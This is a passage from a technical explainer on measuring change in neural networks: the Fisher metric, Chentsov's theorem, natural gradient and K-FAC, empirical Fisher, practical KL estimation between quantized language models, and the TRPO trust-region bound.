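which is the squared length in the old ones. For the coin, R is p(1 − p), so F becomes 1/(p(1 − p)) in terms of the probability. At p = 0.5, a logit step of 0.04 is a probability step of 0.01. The squared Fisher length is 0.25 × 0.0016 = 0.0004 by the first description and 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004 by the second.

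Euclidean distance fails this test, and a change of units can't fix it, because steps that are equally long in logits can have different lengths in probabilities. For example, a step of 0.04 from logit 8 is about 750 times shorter in probability than the same step from logit 0.

Adding up the Fisher lengths of many small steps gives the length of a path, and the shortest path between two models defines a distance. Unlike KL, this distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For two coins with probabilities p and q of landing heads, the distance is 2|arcsin √p − arcsin √q|. A fair coin and one that lands heads 99 times in 100 are 1.37 apart in either direction. Half the square of that distance is 0.94, which falls between the KL divergences in the two directions, 0.64 and 1.61. Moving a coin's logit from 0 to 1 covers a distance of 0.48, while moving it from 8 to infinity covers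 only 0.04. Martens cautions that this distance is not the square root of the KL divergence. The two match, up to a constant factor, only for models that are close together. Finding the shortest path through billions of weights is impractical, so for large networks people use the small-step formula or the KL divergence itself.

### Chentsov's theorem

Any measure that uses only the probabilities is independent of the coordinates, so this property alone does not single out the Fisher matrix. Nikolai Chentsov proved that the Fisher matrix is unique under a stronger requirement, in a book published in Russian in 1972 and in English in 1982.

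Suppose that whenever a model answers "yes", someone tosses a fair coin and records "yes, heads" or "yes, tails". The toss carries no information about the model, so it should not affect how different two models appear. But it does change the Euclidean distance between probability vectors. If the probability of "yes" rises by ε and that of "no" falls by ε, the squared distance is 2ε² before the split and 1.5ε² after it, when each half of "yes" gains ε/2. The squared Fisher length, which adds up (change)²/probability over the outcomes, stays the same. If "yes" has probability p, it contributes ε²/p before the split, and its halves together contribute 2 × (ε/2)²/(p/2) = ε²/p after it.

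The theorem concerns distributions over a finite number of outcomes, all with positive probability. A Riemannian metric assigns a length to every small step between such distributions, using a quadratic formula whose coefficients vary smoothly from point to point. The theorem considers a family of these metrics, one for each number of outcomes. If splitting outcomes at fixed odds never changes a length, the family must be the Fisher metric multiplied by a positive constant. Later mathematicians extended the result to continuous outcomes under further conditions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states the theorem more briefly, as uniqueness under sufficient statistics (summaries of the data that lose no information about the model). The paper uses it to justify a measure of flatness that avoids the rescaling problem Dinh and colleagues found.

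Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a language model meets the positivity condition until sampling software sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. The theorem does not single out KL, because many other divergences also reduce to the Fisher metric for small steps. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, for example, does so with ⅛ in place of ½. Total variation does not, because it depends on absolute changes in probability, not squared ones. The theorem also does not determine which inputs to average over.

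### The natural gradient

Ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss as fast as possible per unit of Euclidean distance. In *Natural gradient works efficiently in learning* (1998), Shun-ichi Amari proposed measuring the step by its effect on the distribution instead. Near θ the loss changes by about gᵀδ, where g is its gradient. We look for the δ that makes this as negative as possible while the KL divergence stays at a small value ε:

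minimize gᵀδ subject to ½ δᵀFδ = ε

With a multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives g + λFδ = 0, so δ must be a negative multiple of F⁻¹g. The constraint fixes the multiple:

δ = −√(2ε / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g

The vector F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. Replacing F with the identity matrix gives the ordinary gradient. In practice, one usually multiplies F⁻¹g by a learning rate instead of fixing ε.

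The coin shows the difference. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, the correct answer is "yes", and the loss is −log p. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step leads to these probabilities:

| Coordinates | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.512 | 0.550 |
| Probability | 0.700 | 0.550 |

The natural gradient gives the same result because it transforms the way a step should. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) proves this briefly by showing that the factors of R in the gradient and in F combine to make the new natural gradient R times the old one.

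Natural gradient steps taken in different coordinates agree only when the steps are small. With a learning rate of 1, the step gives a probability of 0.881 in logit coordinates and 1.000 in probability coordinates. Martens bounds the mismatch by a quantity that grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature of the change of coordinates. The mismatch is zero for linear changes, such as a change of units.

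The KL limit can fail on a large step too. If the logit is 8, the correct answer is "no", and the KL limit is 0.01, the formula gives a step of −7.7, which takes the probability of "yes" from 0.9997 to 0.57. The true KL is 0.56 nats, 56 times the limit, because F was tiny at the start and grew by a factor of several hundred during the step. This is why TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses this formula, checks the actual divergence before it accepts a step.

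When F has a simple form, the natural gradient can help a network learn about things it rarely sees. Sparse autoencoders break the activations of another network down into a large dictionary of features, most of them inactive on any given input. If a feature is active on one input in a thousand, its average gradient is about a thousand times smaller than that of an always-active feature, and so is its entry in F. The natural gradient divides the gradient by that entry, so the feature's rarity no longer shrinks its updates. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved this for their model, BeFOND, in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. On a test of how well features detect known concepts in the language model Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND trained on about 6 million tokens matched existing autoencoders trained on 8 billion. BeFOND also infers features differently, so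 the natural gradient accounts for only part of that gain.

### Directions of zero length

The natural gradient needs the inverse of F, and for most networks F has no inverse. The ReLU rescaling symmetry shows why. In the two-weight network, a slight rescaling moves the weights in the direction v = (w, −a). Since log p(y) stays constant along that path for every y, s(y)ᵀv is zero, and so

vᵀFv = average of (s(y)ᵀv)² = 0

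Continuous changes of basis in an attention head also add directions in weight space along which the KL-based distance is zero. Reordering units adds no such directions, because there is no small step from one order to another.

Using a limited set of probe inputs adds more directions of zero length. With K possible outputs and N inputs, F has at most N(K − 1) independent directions of nonzero length. For 50,000 images in ten classes, that limit is 450,000, so in a network with ten million weights, at least 9.55 million independent directions have zero length under F. Moving the weights along some of them may still change the outputs on other inputs.

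The zeros that come from symmetries are correct for measuring change. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are at Fisher distance zero because the curve between them has no Fisher length. These zeros are a nuisance when choosing a step, because adding any multiple of v to the natural gradient doesn't affect the loss or the KL to first order. The pseudoinverse is a common way to choose among the possible steps, and it gives the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

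This version already fixes the problem ordinary gradient descent had on the two-weight network, where one step took the logit from 3 to 2.83 with weights (1, 1) but to −854 with weights (100, 0.01). A natural gradient step with the same learning rate takes the logit to 2.79 in both cases.

Large networks need a more numerically stable method, usually damping, which replaces F⁻¹g with (F + λI)⁻¹g for some positive λ. Grosse's course notes chapter *Second-Order Optimization* explains the effect through the eigenvalues of F. In a direction with eigenvalue ν, the undamped method divides the gradient by ν and the damped method divides it by ν + λ. If ν is much larger than λ, damping makes little difference. If ν is close to zero, damping keeps the method from multiplying the gradient by more than 1/λ. Martens reports that damped steps make much more progress than even optimally scaled undamped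 ones.

Damping penalizes Euclidean distance, so the result again depends partly on the coordinates. With λ = 1, the same step as before takes the logit to 2.91 from (1, 1) but still to 2.79 from (100, 0.01), where damping has almost no effect because the relevant eigenvalue is about 4,000. Grosse adds that full invariance may not be desirable, because ordinary gradient descent's bias toward directions of high curvature can help learning.

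### Making the matrix small enough to use

For a billion weights, F has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. One can measure the length of a single step without F by averaging the squared changes in log-probability. Martens describes how to multiply a vector by F without storing F, but inverting F is much harder.

The best-known approximation is K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced. It rests on a fact about layers. For one example, the gradient of the weight that connects input j to unit i is the product aⱼeᵢ, where aⱼ is the incoming activation and eᵢ is the error signal that backpropagation delivers to the unit. An entry of F within the layer is therefore an average of the form

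average of (aⱼ aₗ eᵢ eₖ)

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) describes the two approximations that follow. K-FAC treats activations and errors as independent, so the average of aⱼaₗeᵢeₖ becomes (average of aⱼaₗ) × (average of eᵢeₖ). It also ignores interactions between layers. Each layer then needs only two small matrices, A for its inputs and B for its errors. To apply the inverse, one multiplies the layer's gradient matrix by B⁻¹ on one side and A⁻¹ on the other.

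In a network of ten layers with 1,000 by 1,000 weights each, the full F has 10¹⁴ entries, the blocks for single layers have 10¹³ in total, and the K-FAC matrices have 2 × 10⁷, twice the number of weights. Martens and Grosse report that a K-FAC update takes only several times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. A cruder approximation keeps only the diagonal of F. Some methods use it to penalize changes to important weights, so that a network does not forget earlier tasks.

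### The "empirical Fisher"

Many programs compute a different matrix called the empirical Fisher, which averages the same outer products but takes y from the labels in the training data rather than from the model's own distribution. This takes almost no extra computation, because training computes those gradients anyway. But the averages that vanished in the derivation do so only when y comes from the model, so the empirical Fisher has no general connection to KL divergence.

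At a logit of 8, the true F is 0.000335. The empirical version is (1 − p)², about 3,000 times too small, if the label is "yes", and p², about 3,000 times too large, if it is "no". A network that fits its training labels almost perfectly can therefore have an empirical Fisher close to zero, as though its weights could move a long way without affecting the outputs.

Martens shows how using the empirical Fisher in place of F disrupts training. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean θ, and a single data point at 0, the gradient is θ, the true F is 1 and the empirical version is θ². With a learning rate of 0.1, a natural gradient step from θ = 0.1 moves θ to 0.09. Dividing by the empirical version gives 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1/0.01 = −0.9, which is nine times as far from the minimum as the starting point. The widely used optimizer Adam draws on the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, but it reduces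 the problem by dividing by a square root and averaging over past steps.

### Does any metric work if one keeps track of it?

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that any metric, not just the Fisher matrix, gives invariant distances if one transforms it along with the coordinates. Euclidean distance uses the identity matrix as its metric. People leave the identity out of their formulas because multiplying by it does nothing, so when they change coordinates they forget that it should become (Rᵀ)⁻¹R⁻¹. Similarly, someone who switches from metres to centimetres gets the same distance as before if they count each centimetre as a hundredth of a metre. Gradient descent also becomes invariant, in the limit of small steps, if one transforms the metric.

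The mistake can change the scores used to compare models. Kristiadi and colleagues computed one such score, the Laplace log marginal likelihood, for a trained network. It was −212.7 in the ordinary weights and −227.1 after they rewrote the same network with the length and direction of the weights as separate parameters. With the correct transformation, the score does not change.

Invariance under reparameterization is not enough to justify KL, because other measures are also invariant. The empirical Fisher transforms correctly under reparameterization, as Martens shows, but it does not measure the change in the outputs. *Monge SAM* (2025) derives an invariant measure of sharpness from the geometry of the loss, partly because the Fisher version works only for models that output probabilities.

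But carrying a metric over to new coordinates preserves the original choice of metric without justifying it. If we start with Euclidean distance in logits, the steps from 0 to 1 and from 8 to 9 are equally long in any coordinates, but if we start with Euclidean distance in probabilities, the first step is much longer. Transforming the metric correctly can't tell us which to choose. The Fisher metric does have a justification, because it measures how much a step changes the distribution. Symmetries are a further difficulty, which Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave aside. The points (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are related by a symmetry, but they are still two different points in one coordinate system, and the Euclidean distance between them stays about 99 when the metric is carried over to other coordinates.

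Their criticism applies more strongly to damping. F is zero in some directions, so it is not strictly a metric on the weights, and the damped matrix F + λI no longer measures only the distance between distributions. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) faces the same problem with changes to activations instead of weights. Its damping term uses a reference metric, and the results are consistent across coordinates only if that metric is transformed with them rather than reset to the identity each time. The paper acknowledges that the reference is "not a canonical choice". In directions where F is zero or small, a damped natural gradient therefore depends on a choice of reference metric that KL divergence does not determine.

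### Does K-FAC succeed for some other reason?

K-FAC's speed may not be evidence that KL is the right way to measure a step. *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization* (Benzing, 2022) compares K-FAC with exact natural gradients, the method it is meant to approximate. These can be computed in small networks if F comes from a limited number of examples. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than natural gradients computed exactly on each batch. If K-FAC worked because it was close to natural gradients, it should not beat them by so much.

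Benzing ruled out several explanations for K-FAC's advantage. K-FAC normally estimates its matrices from more data, but it still did better when both methods used the same amount. It also did better on a training set of only 1,000 images, where the gradient, F and the inverse were all exact, and in a network with one layer, where there are no interactions between layers to ignore. The decisive factor was the damping. K-FAC adds a multiple of the identity to A and to B separately. With standard damping, which adds it to their combined matrix, K-FAC did no better than ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Benzing concludes that K-FAC works because it resembles a simpler method, gradient descent on neurons, which uses A and leaves out B. That method often trained faster than K-FAC.

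Later work supports the finding. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, found that exact methods performed much worse than K-FAC in two simplified learning problems, and they derived updates like those of K-FAC without using F. In their account, such updates correct for inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a survey of optimizers, concludes that K-FAC has its own geometry and is more than a shortcut. An older paper, *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019), proves that K-FAC can match exact natural gradients in very wide two-layer ReLU networks after a particular transformation of the inputs. These are special conditions, so the result is compatible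 with Benzing's finding that the two usually differ.

The evidence against K-FAC as an approximation is strong, at least on small problems, and its speed should not count as evidence for KL. This does not affect the formula ½ δᵀFδ, which describes how much a step changes the outputs, not how fast a network will learn. Martens had already observed that the geometric derivation gives no obvious reason why a natural gradient step should make more progress than an ordinary one. In Benzing's test on 1,000 images, however, exact natural gradients still beat ordinary gradient descent.

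Gradient descent on neurons measures a step by how much it changes each layer's own outputs, rather than by plain distance between weights. If a layer's weight matrix changes by D, its output for an incoming activation vector a changes by Da. The method uses only the matrix A, which together with D determines the average squared length of Da. This measure lies between the two measures the argument started from, and it is similar to the limits that newer spectral-norm optimizers place on each layer.

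## How is the divergence between two models measured in practice?

The Fisher formula approximates the KL divergence for a small step. To compare two finished models, researchers usually run both on the same text and compare the probabilities they assign. The result depends on five choices: which inputs to use, which model continues them, which direction of KL to compute, whether to measure over one token or a whole response, and whether to sum over the full vocabulary or use only sampled tokens.

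Quantized language models are a good test case. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. This changes nearly every weight slightly, but users want the model to behave as before.

### Choosing the text

Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies on five sets of text. She counted a decision as changed when the most probable next token changed. The same mean KL corresponded to different numbers of changed decisions on different text. For a given model, the number of changed decisions per unit of √KL varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, and was lowest on school maths problems and highest on Wikipedia text.

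Most of this variation comes from averaging over tokens. Suppose one copy diverges by 0.01 nats at each of 100 tokens, and another by 1 nat at a single token and 0 at the other 99. The mean KL is 0.01 nats in both cases. In these data, the total variation (TV) at a token was roughly half the square root of its KL, so the mean TV is about 0.05 for the first copy and 0.005 for the second. Solutions to maths problems resemble the second case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

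KL is good for ranking compression methods within one study but works less well between studies. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of compressed copies whose rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10 percent. When both copies came from the same original model and were tested on the same text, ranking by KL gave the wrong order in 0.2 percent of pairs. Across different models and texts, the error rate was 10.8 percent for KL and 1.3 percent for TV.

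### Whose outputs, and in which direction

In teacher forcing, both models process the same text, which can come from any source, and each outputs probabilities for the next token at every position. Compression studies usually use text generated by the original model and measure forward KL, because they examine how compression changed the original's behaviour. Reinforcement learning usually uses reverse KL, because training already produces samples from the changed model.

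Reverse KL is more sensitive to new behaviour, such as the answer that rose from 1 to 50 percent, and forward KL is more sensitive to lost behaviour. For example, if the original gives a token a probability of 1 percent and a copy gives it one in a million, forward KL is 0.082 nats and reverse KL is 0.010 nats.

### Nats per token, per response and per byte

For whole responses, the chain rule gives

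KL(p||q) = average over responses y from p of Σₜ KL( p(·|y₍<t₎) || q(·|y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before token t. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats per response. At 0.01 nats, the TV for one token is at most 0.07, and an observer would learn very little from it. Ten nats correspond to odds of about 22,000 to 1, so a single response would usually identify the model. Both figures describe the same two models, and neither means anything without its unit.

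The chain rule holds only if the responses are sampled from p, the first argument. Averaging the per-token KL over human-written text, or over text from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, still gives a valid comparison on that text. But multiplying that average by the length doesn't give the KL divergence between the models' responses.

Per-token KL is undefined between models with different vocabularies, because their next-token distributions cover different sets of outcomes. One model may write "unhappy" as a single token and the other as two. Both models still assign a probability to the whole text, so one can compare their log-probabilities for the same text, divided by its length in bytes. A string can often be split into tokens in several ways, and its full probability is the sum over all of them, but people usually count only the standard split.

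*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median divergence, across 50 popular models, of 0.44 bits per byte after 8-bit quantization and 0.49 after 4-bit. At four bytes per token, a typical figure for English, 0.49 bits per byte is about 1.4 nats per token. Almeida Felicio found a median of 0.108 nats per token for simple 4-bit rounding, less than a tenth as much. The two studies used different models, texts and methods. The larger figures were calculated from log-likelihoods of texts, and they are almost the same for 8-bit and 4-bit copies. In direct comparisons of token probabilities, 8-bit copies are much closer to the original, so something other than rounding the weights probably accounts for most of the 0.44.

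### Estimating KL from samples

At one position, the exact KL is a sum over the vocabulary, perhaps 150,000 terms, which a computer can add up quickly. The number of possible responses is far too large for that, so researchers draw samples. In the note *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), the reinforcement-learning researcher John Schulman described three estimators that are now standard. Draw x from q, let r = p(x)/q(x), and estimate KL(q||p) by averaging one of these:

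k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. It is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the KL divergence, but single values can be negative and vary widely. The second, k2, is never negative, but it is biased. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero under q, so it introduces no bias. It also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. Since log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative either.

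For q = (0.5, 0.5) and p = (0.6, 0.4), r is 1.2 for the first outcome and 0.8 for the second:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.182 | 0.223 | 0.0204 | 0.203 |
| k2 | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0208 | 0.0041 |
| k3 | 0.0177 | 0.0231 | 0.0204 | 0.0027 |

The true KL is 0.0204, and the standard deviation of k1 is ten times that. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take nearly 10,000 samples with k1 and two with k3.

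The advantage of k2 and k3 over k1 shrinks as the distributions move apart. Schulman tested the estimators on two pairs of Gaussians. For the pair with a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. For the pair with a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the true KL for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3. The bias of k2 grew from 0.2 percent of the true KL in the first pair to 25 percent in the second.

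When two models are far apart, k3 can be a much worse estimator than k1. Suppose there are two outcomes, and q gives the rare one a probability of 0.001 while p gives it 0.5. The true KL(q||p) is 0.69. On the common outcome, k1 is 0.69 and k3 is 0.19, but on the rare one k3 is 493. With 100 samples from q, there is a 90 percent chance of never drawing the rare outcome, in which case the k3 estimate is 0.19. The standard deviation of k3 is about 70 times that of k1.

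Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, saw this with a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. The KL from the original model averaged 6.76 nats per response over 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 and k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. Occasional negative reviews distorted the k3 estimate because the original model gave them far higher probability than the trained one did. They attribute the bias in k3 to numerical instability.

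Their own estimator samples a response, computes the exact KL over the vocabulary at every position, and adds up the results. This takes little extra computation because both models have to calculate those probabilities anyway. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance never exceeds that of k1. In the same test it gave 6.76 ± 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples for the same precision. The remaining randomness comes from which responses are sampled.

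None of these estimators corrects for samples from the wrong source. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that k3 is unbiased only for tokens from the sampling model. On other text, its average is still nonnegative but doesn't estimate KL in either direction.

### Using an estimate as a training loss

Reinforcement learning often adds a penalty for reverse KL from a reference model. Training needs the gradient of this penalty, and an estimator that gives the right KL on average can still give the wrong gradient. This is because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of the weights on which samples appear.

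There are two places to put the estimate. Placed in the loss, the program differentiates it directly. Placed in the reward, it is a fixed number for each response, and the learning algorithm makes responses with a high penalty less likely. For the two-outcome example, with q as the trained model and p as the reference, the average gradients with respect to the trained model's logit are:

| | In the loss | In the reward |
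|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | −0.101 |
| k2 | −0.101 | −0.002 |
| k3 | −0.100 | −0.001 |

The correct gradient is −0.101. When k1 is used in the loss, it adds noise but doesn't pull the model toward the reference, because the score vector averages to zero. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that k2 gives the correct gradient even though its value is wrong, and that k3 gives the gradient of forward KL. The forward and reverse KL gradients are nearly equal here because the models are close. If the trained model gives one answer a probability of 99 percent and the reference gives it 50 percent, the forward gradient is almost eleven times the reverse one.

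When k3 is used in the reward, it produces the gradient of reverse KL minus the gradient of forward KL. In the 99 percent case, this difference has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the model further from its reference.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, when training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every penalty strength. With k1 in the loss, it was unstable in many runs. Putting k3 in the loss, as the widely used training algorithm GRPO does, was stable despite the bias. Putting k1 in the reward was also stable and gave better models. At the weakest penalty, the Qwen model's scores were 6 percent higher in relative terms on maths and 19 percent higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4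 percent.

The gradients explain the failures well. The gap between the two stable methods is weaker evidence about bias, because the methods differ in noise and also penalize different directions of KL.

### Zeros, truncated sums and bounded measures

Rounding can make KL infinite, because it turns very small probabilities into exact zeros. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with 8-bit copies of it, using a 16-bit number format called FP16. About 38 percent of the probabilities became zero, and one standard function in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, returned infinity for at least 97 percent of tokens.

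TV and JS stay finite in such cases, which is partly why *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses them for quantized models. But their upper limits make it hard to tell a bad copy from a far worse one. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 1. If a copy gives that token a probability of one in a thousand, KL is 6.9, and if it gives one in a million, KL is 13.8. JS is 0.69 in both cases.

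The same flatness can help or hurt in training. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer "No idea" to questions about selected facts while keeping their other outputs the same. When the target token has a probability of 0.001, the gradient with respect to the logits has a size of about 2 for KL and about 0.007 for JS. They found that the large KL gradient damaged the model early on, before the term that protects other outputs had any effect, while JS kept unlearning and protection in balance. But a loss with almost no gradient when two models are very different would be a poor choice for making them more alike.

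Many studies save memory by keeping only the most probable tokens. It is safe to merge the rest into one outcome, which never raises KL or TV. When Almeida Felicio kept 64 tokens and merged the others, the full-vocabulary KL was larger by a median of only 0.3 percent. Dropping the rest is riskier because the sum can then be negative, which a KL divergence never is. For example, if the original gives its top ten tokens 90 percent of the probability in total, and a copy raises each of them in proportion to reach 95 percent, the sum over those ten is −0.049. With the remaining tokens merged into an eleventh outcome, the KL is 0.021.

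### Rounding errors and repeated runs

Negative values also appear in calculations that use the full vocabulary. When two distributions are close, KL is a tiny difference between much larger numbers, and the rounding error can be larger than the KL itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of two exponential distributions with rates 1 and 1.0001. Their KL is r − 1 − log r with r = 1.0001, or about 0.000000005, but PyTorch returns exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. k3 has the same formula, so code that evaluates it directly loses accuracy in the same way.

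The errors are largest for copies that are almost perfect, where users most want precision. On 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, PyTorch's usual KL function understated the divergence of one 8-bit copy by 19 percent and gave negative values for 30 percent of the tokens. The usual advice is to replace negative values with zero, which hides the problem but leaves the positive errors in place. Fixing the function alone didn't help much, because the probabilities it received were already rounded. Computing KL directly from the logits removed the error.

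Rounding can also make two runs of the same weights differ. A language model can process a text all at once, or token by token while reusing stored results, and the two methods add numbers in a different order. Yang and colleagues measured the true KL between them as about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.00002 in FP16 and 0.001 in BF16, the 16-bit format in which most language models run. A measured divergence of 0.001 in BF16 may therefore come from rounding alone. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to about 1 nat, which is consistent with Price and colleagues finding that two programs running identical weights produced distinguishable responses.

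In training, such noise can move a model away from a perfect solution. Yang and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a teacher, starting from an exact copy of it, so the correct gradient was zero. The standard code still changed the weights in every run. In the worst setting, with FP16, a vocabulary of 152,000 and a high learning rate, the student's top choice ended up differing from the teacher's 97 percent of the time. This fell to 6 percent at a learning rate a hundred times lower, and to below 1 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. The error came from the gradient of the softmax step, and code that worked directly from the logits left every weight unchanged.

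### Quantized models with the same score and different answers

Accuracy can stay level while many answers change, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) attributes this point to Dutta and colleagues, who proposed reporting KL and the share of flipped answers alongside accuracy. Qamar and colleagues tested 4-bit copies on PIQA, a set of 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks. A flip here is an answer that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Uniform formats store all weights at one precision, and mixed formats keep the more sensitive weights at a higher precision.

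| Model and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B, uniform | 68.9% | 68.7% | 4.84% | 0.560 |
| Teuken-7B, mixed | 68.9% | 69.2% | 3.43% | 0.136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uniform | 77.3% | 77.2% | 4.08% | 0.215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | 77.3% | 77.1% | 2.72% | 0.052 |
| Mistral-7B, uniform | 78.8% | 76.9% | 4.08% | 0.030 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 78.8% | 77.6% | 3.26% | 0.009 |

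In the first row, about 89 answers flipped, roughly 46 for the worse and 43 for the better, so accuracy barely changed. Within each model, TV is higher for the format that flips more answers. It is a poor guide for comparing different models, since Mistral has the smallest TV but the largest loss of accuracy.

The study's choice of measures partly explains this. The TV covers all possible next tokens after the prompt, but the test compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. A copy can therefore move a lot of probability among tokens that begin none of those answers without changing its test result. Counting flips can also miss changes. On a set of yes/no questions, two small models answered "true" every time at every precision, so they had no flips.

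When both measures refer to the same event, they agree much better. Across the 802 copies that Almeida Felicio studied, the median ratio of the share of positions where the top token changed to the mean TV was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 in 95 percent of cases. If a copy has a mean TV of 0.05, about one top choice in twenty has changed. No theorem guarantees this ratio. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) checked it on a small model that makes classification decisions and found a median of 0.92 for rounded weights on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar input, however, the ratio across all its compression methods was between 0.5 and 2 in only 57 percent of cases.

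A model's output distribution can change while its benchmark accuracy barely does. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) distinguishes quantized copies that keep the original's benchmark scores from copies that keep its output distribution. One 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9 percent of the original's average score, but the two models' distributions overlapped by only 95.4 percent (1 minus the total variation distance), with a KL divergence of 0.024 nats per token. With the paper's method, keeping the scores took 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight, and keeping nearly all of the distribution took 5.0 to 6.6.

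They also compared two quantized copies of Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The 4.7-bit copy had a slightly higher average score than the 5.7-bit copy. But on 1,319 maths problems, it wrote 2.2 percent more reasoning tokens than the original, while the 5.7-bit copy wrote no more than the original. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found a likely reason in 3-bit models. Their KL from the original was highest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a model may reconsider, and quantization had little effect on the tokens that carry out the calculation. Averaging KL over all tokens dilutes a change concentrated at such words.

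Models with equal divergence can also differ greatly in accuracy. Almeida Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B, each with some weights set to zero by a different method. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats per token on maths problems and changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but one lost 33 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 5.

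## Why do training methods limit divergence instead of weight movement?

Engineers also use divergence during training to limit how much one update can change a model's outputs. The practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. The model's policy is its probability distribution over actions in each state. For a language model, an action is a token, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far.

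In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, which goes out of date as soon as the model's weights change. Generating responses is slow, so engineers usually collect a large batch from a policy π_old and take several gradient steps on that batch. From the second step on, the policy being trained, π, differs from the policy that generated the responses.

### What old data can predict

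Training corrects part of the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio r = π(token)/π_old(token), so a token counts twice if π gives it twice the probability that π_old gave it. This corrects for how often π chooses each token in a given context, but not for how often it reaches that context. Different early tokens lead to different contexts, and the old data contain little about contexts that π_old rarely reached.

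Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either A or B, and earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of them is A. The old policy writes A with a probability of 0.2 each time, so its average reward is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. In its data, writing A usually earns the reward, because the other token is usually B. If we estimate the effect of changing each token's probability of A as though the other's stayed at 0.2, raising both to p should give an average reward of 0.32 + 1.2(p − 0.2), but the actual average is 2p(1 − p).

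| New probability of A | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the predicted reward exceeds the largest possible reward, while the actual reward is lower than at the start. The prediction's error is 2(p − 0.2)², where |p − 0.2| is the total variation (TV) between the two policies at each token. The prediction is therefore reliable only while the probabilities stay close to the old ones, regardless of how far the weights moved.

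### The TRPO bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned this observation into a guarantee. Let η(π) be the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more total reward the old policy expects if it takes action a in state s than it expects from s on average. The surrogate objective, which stands in for η during training, is

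L(π) = η(π_old) + Σₛ ρ_old(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a)

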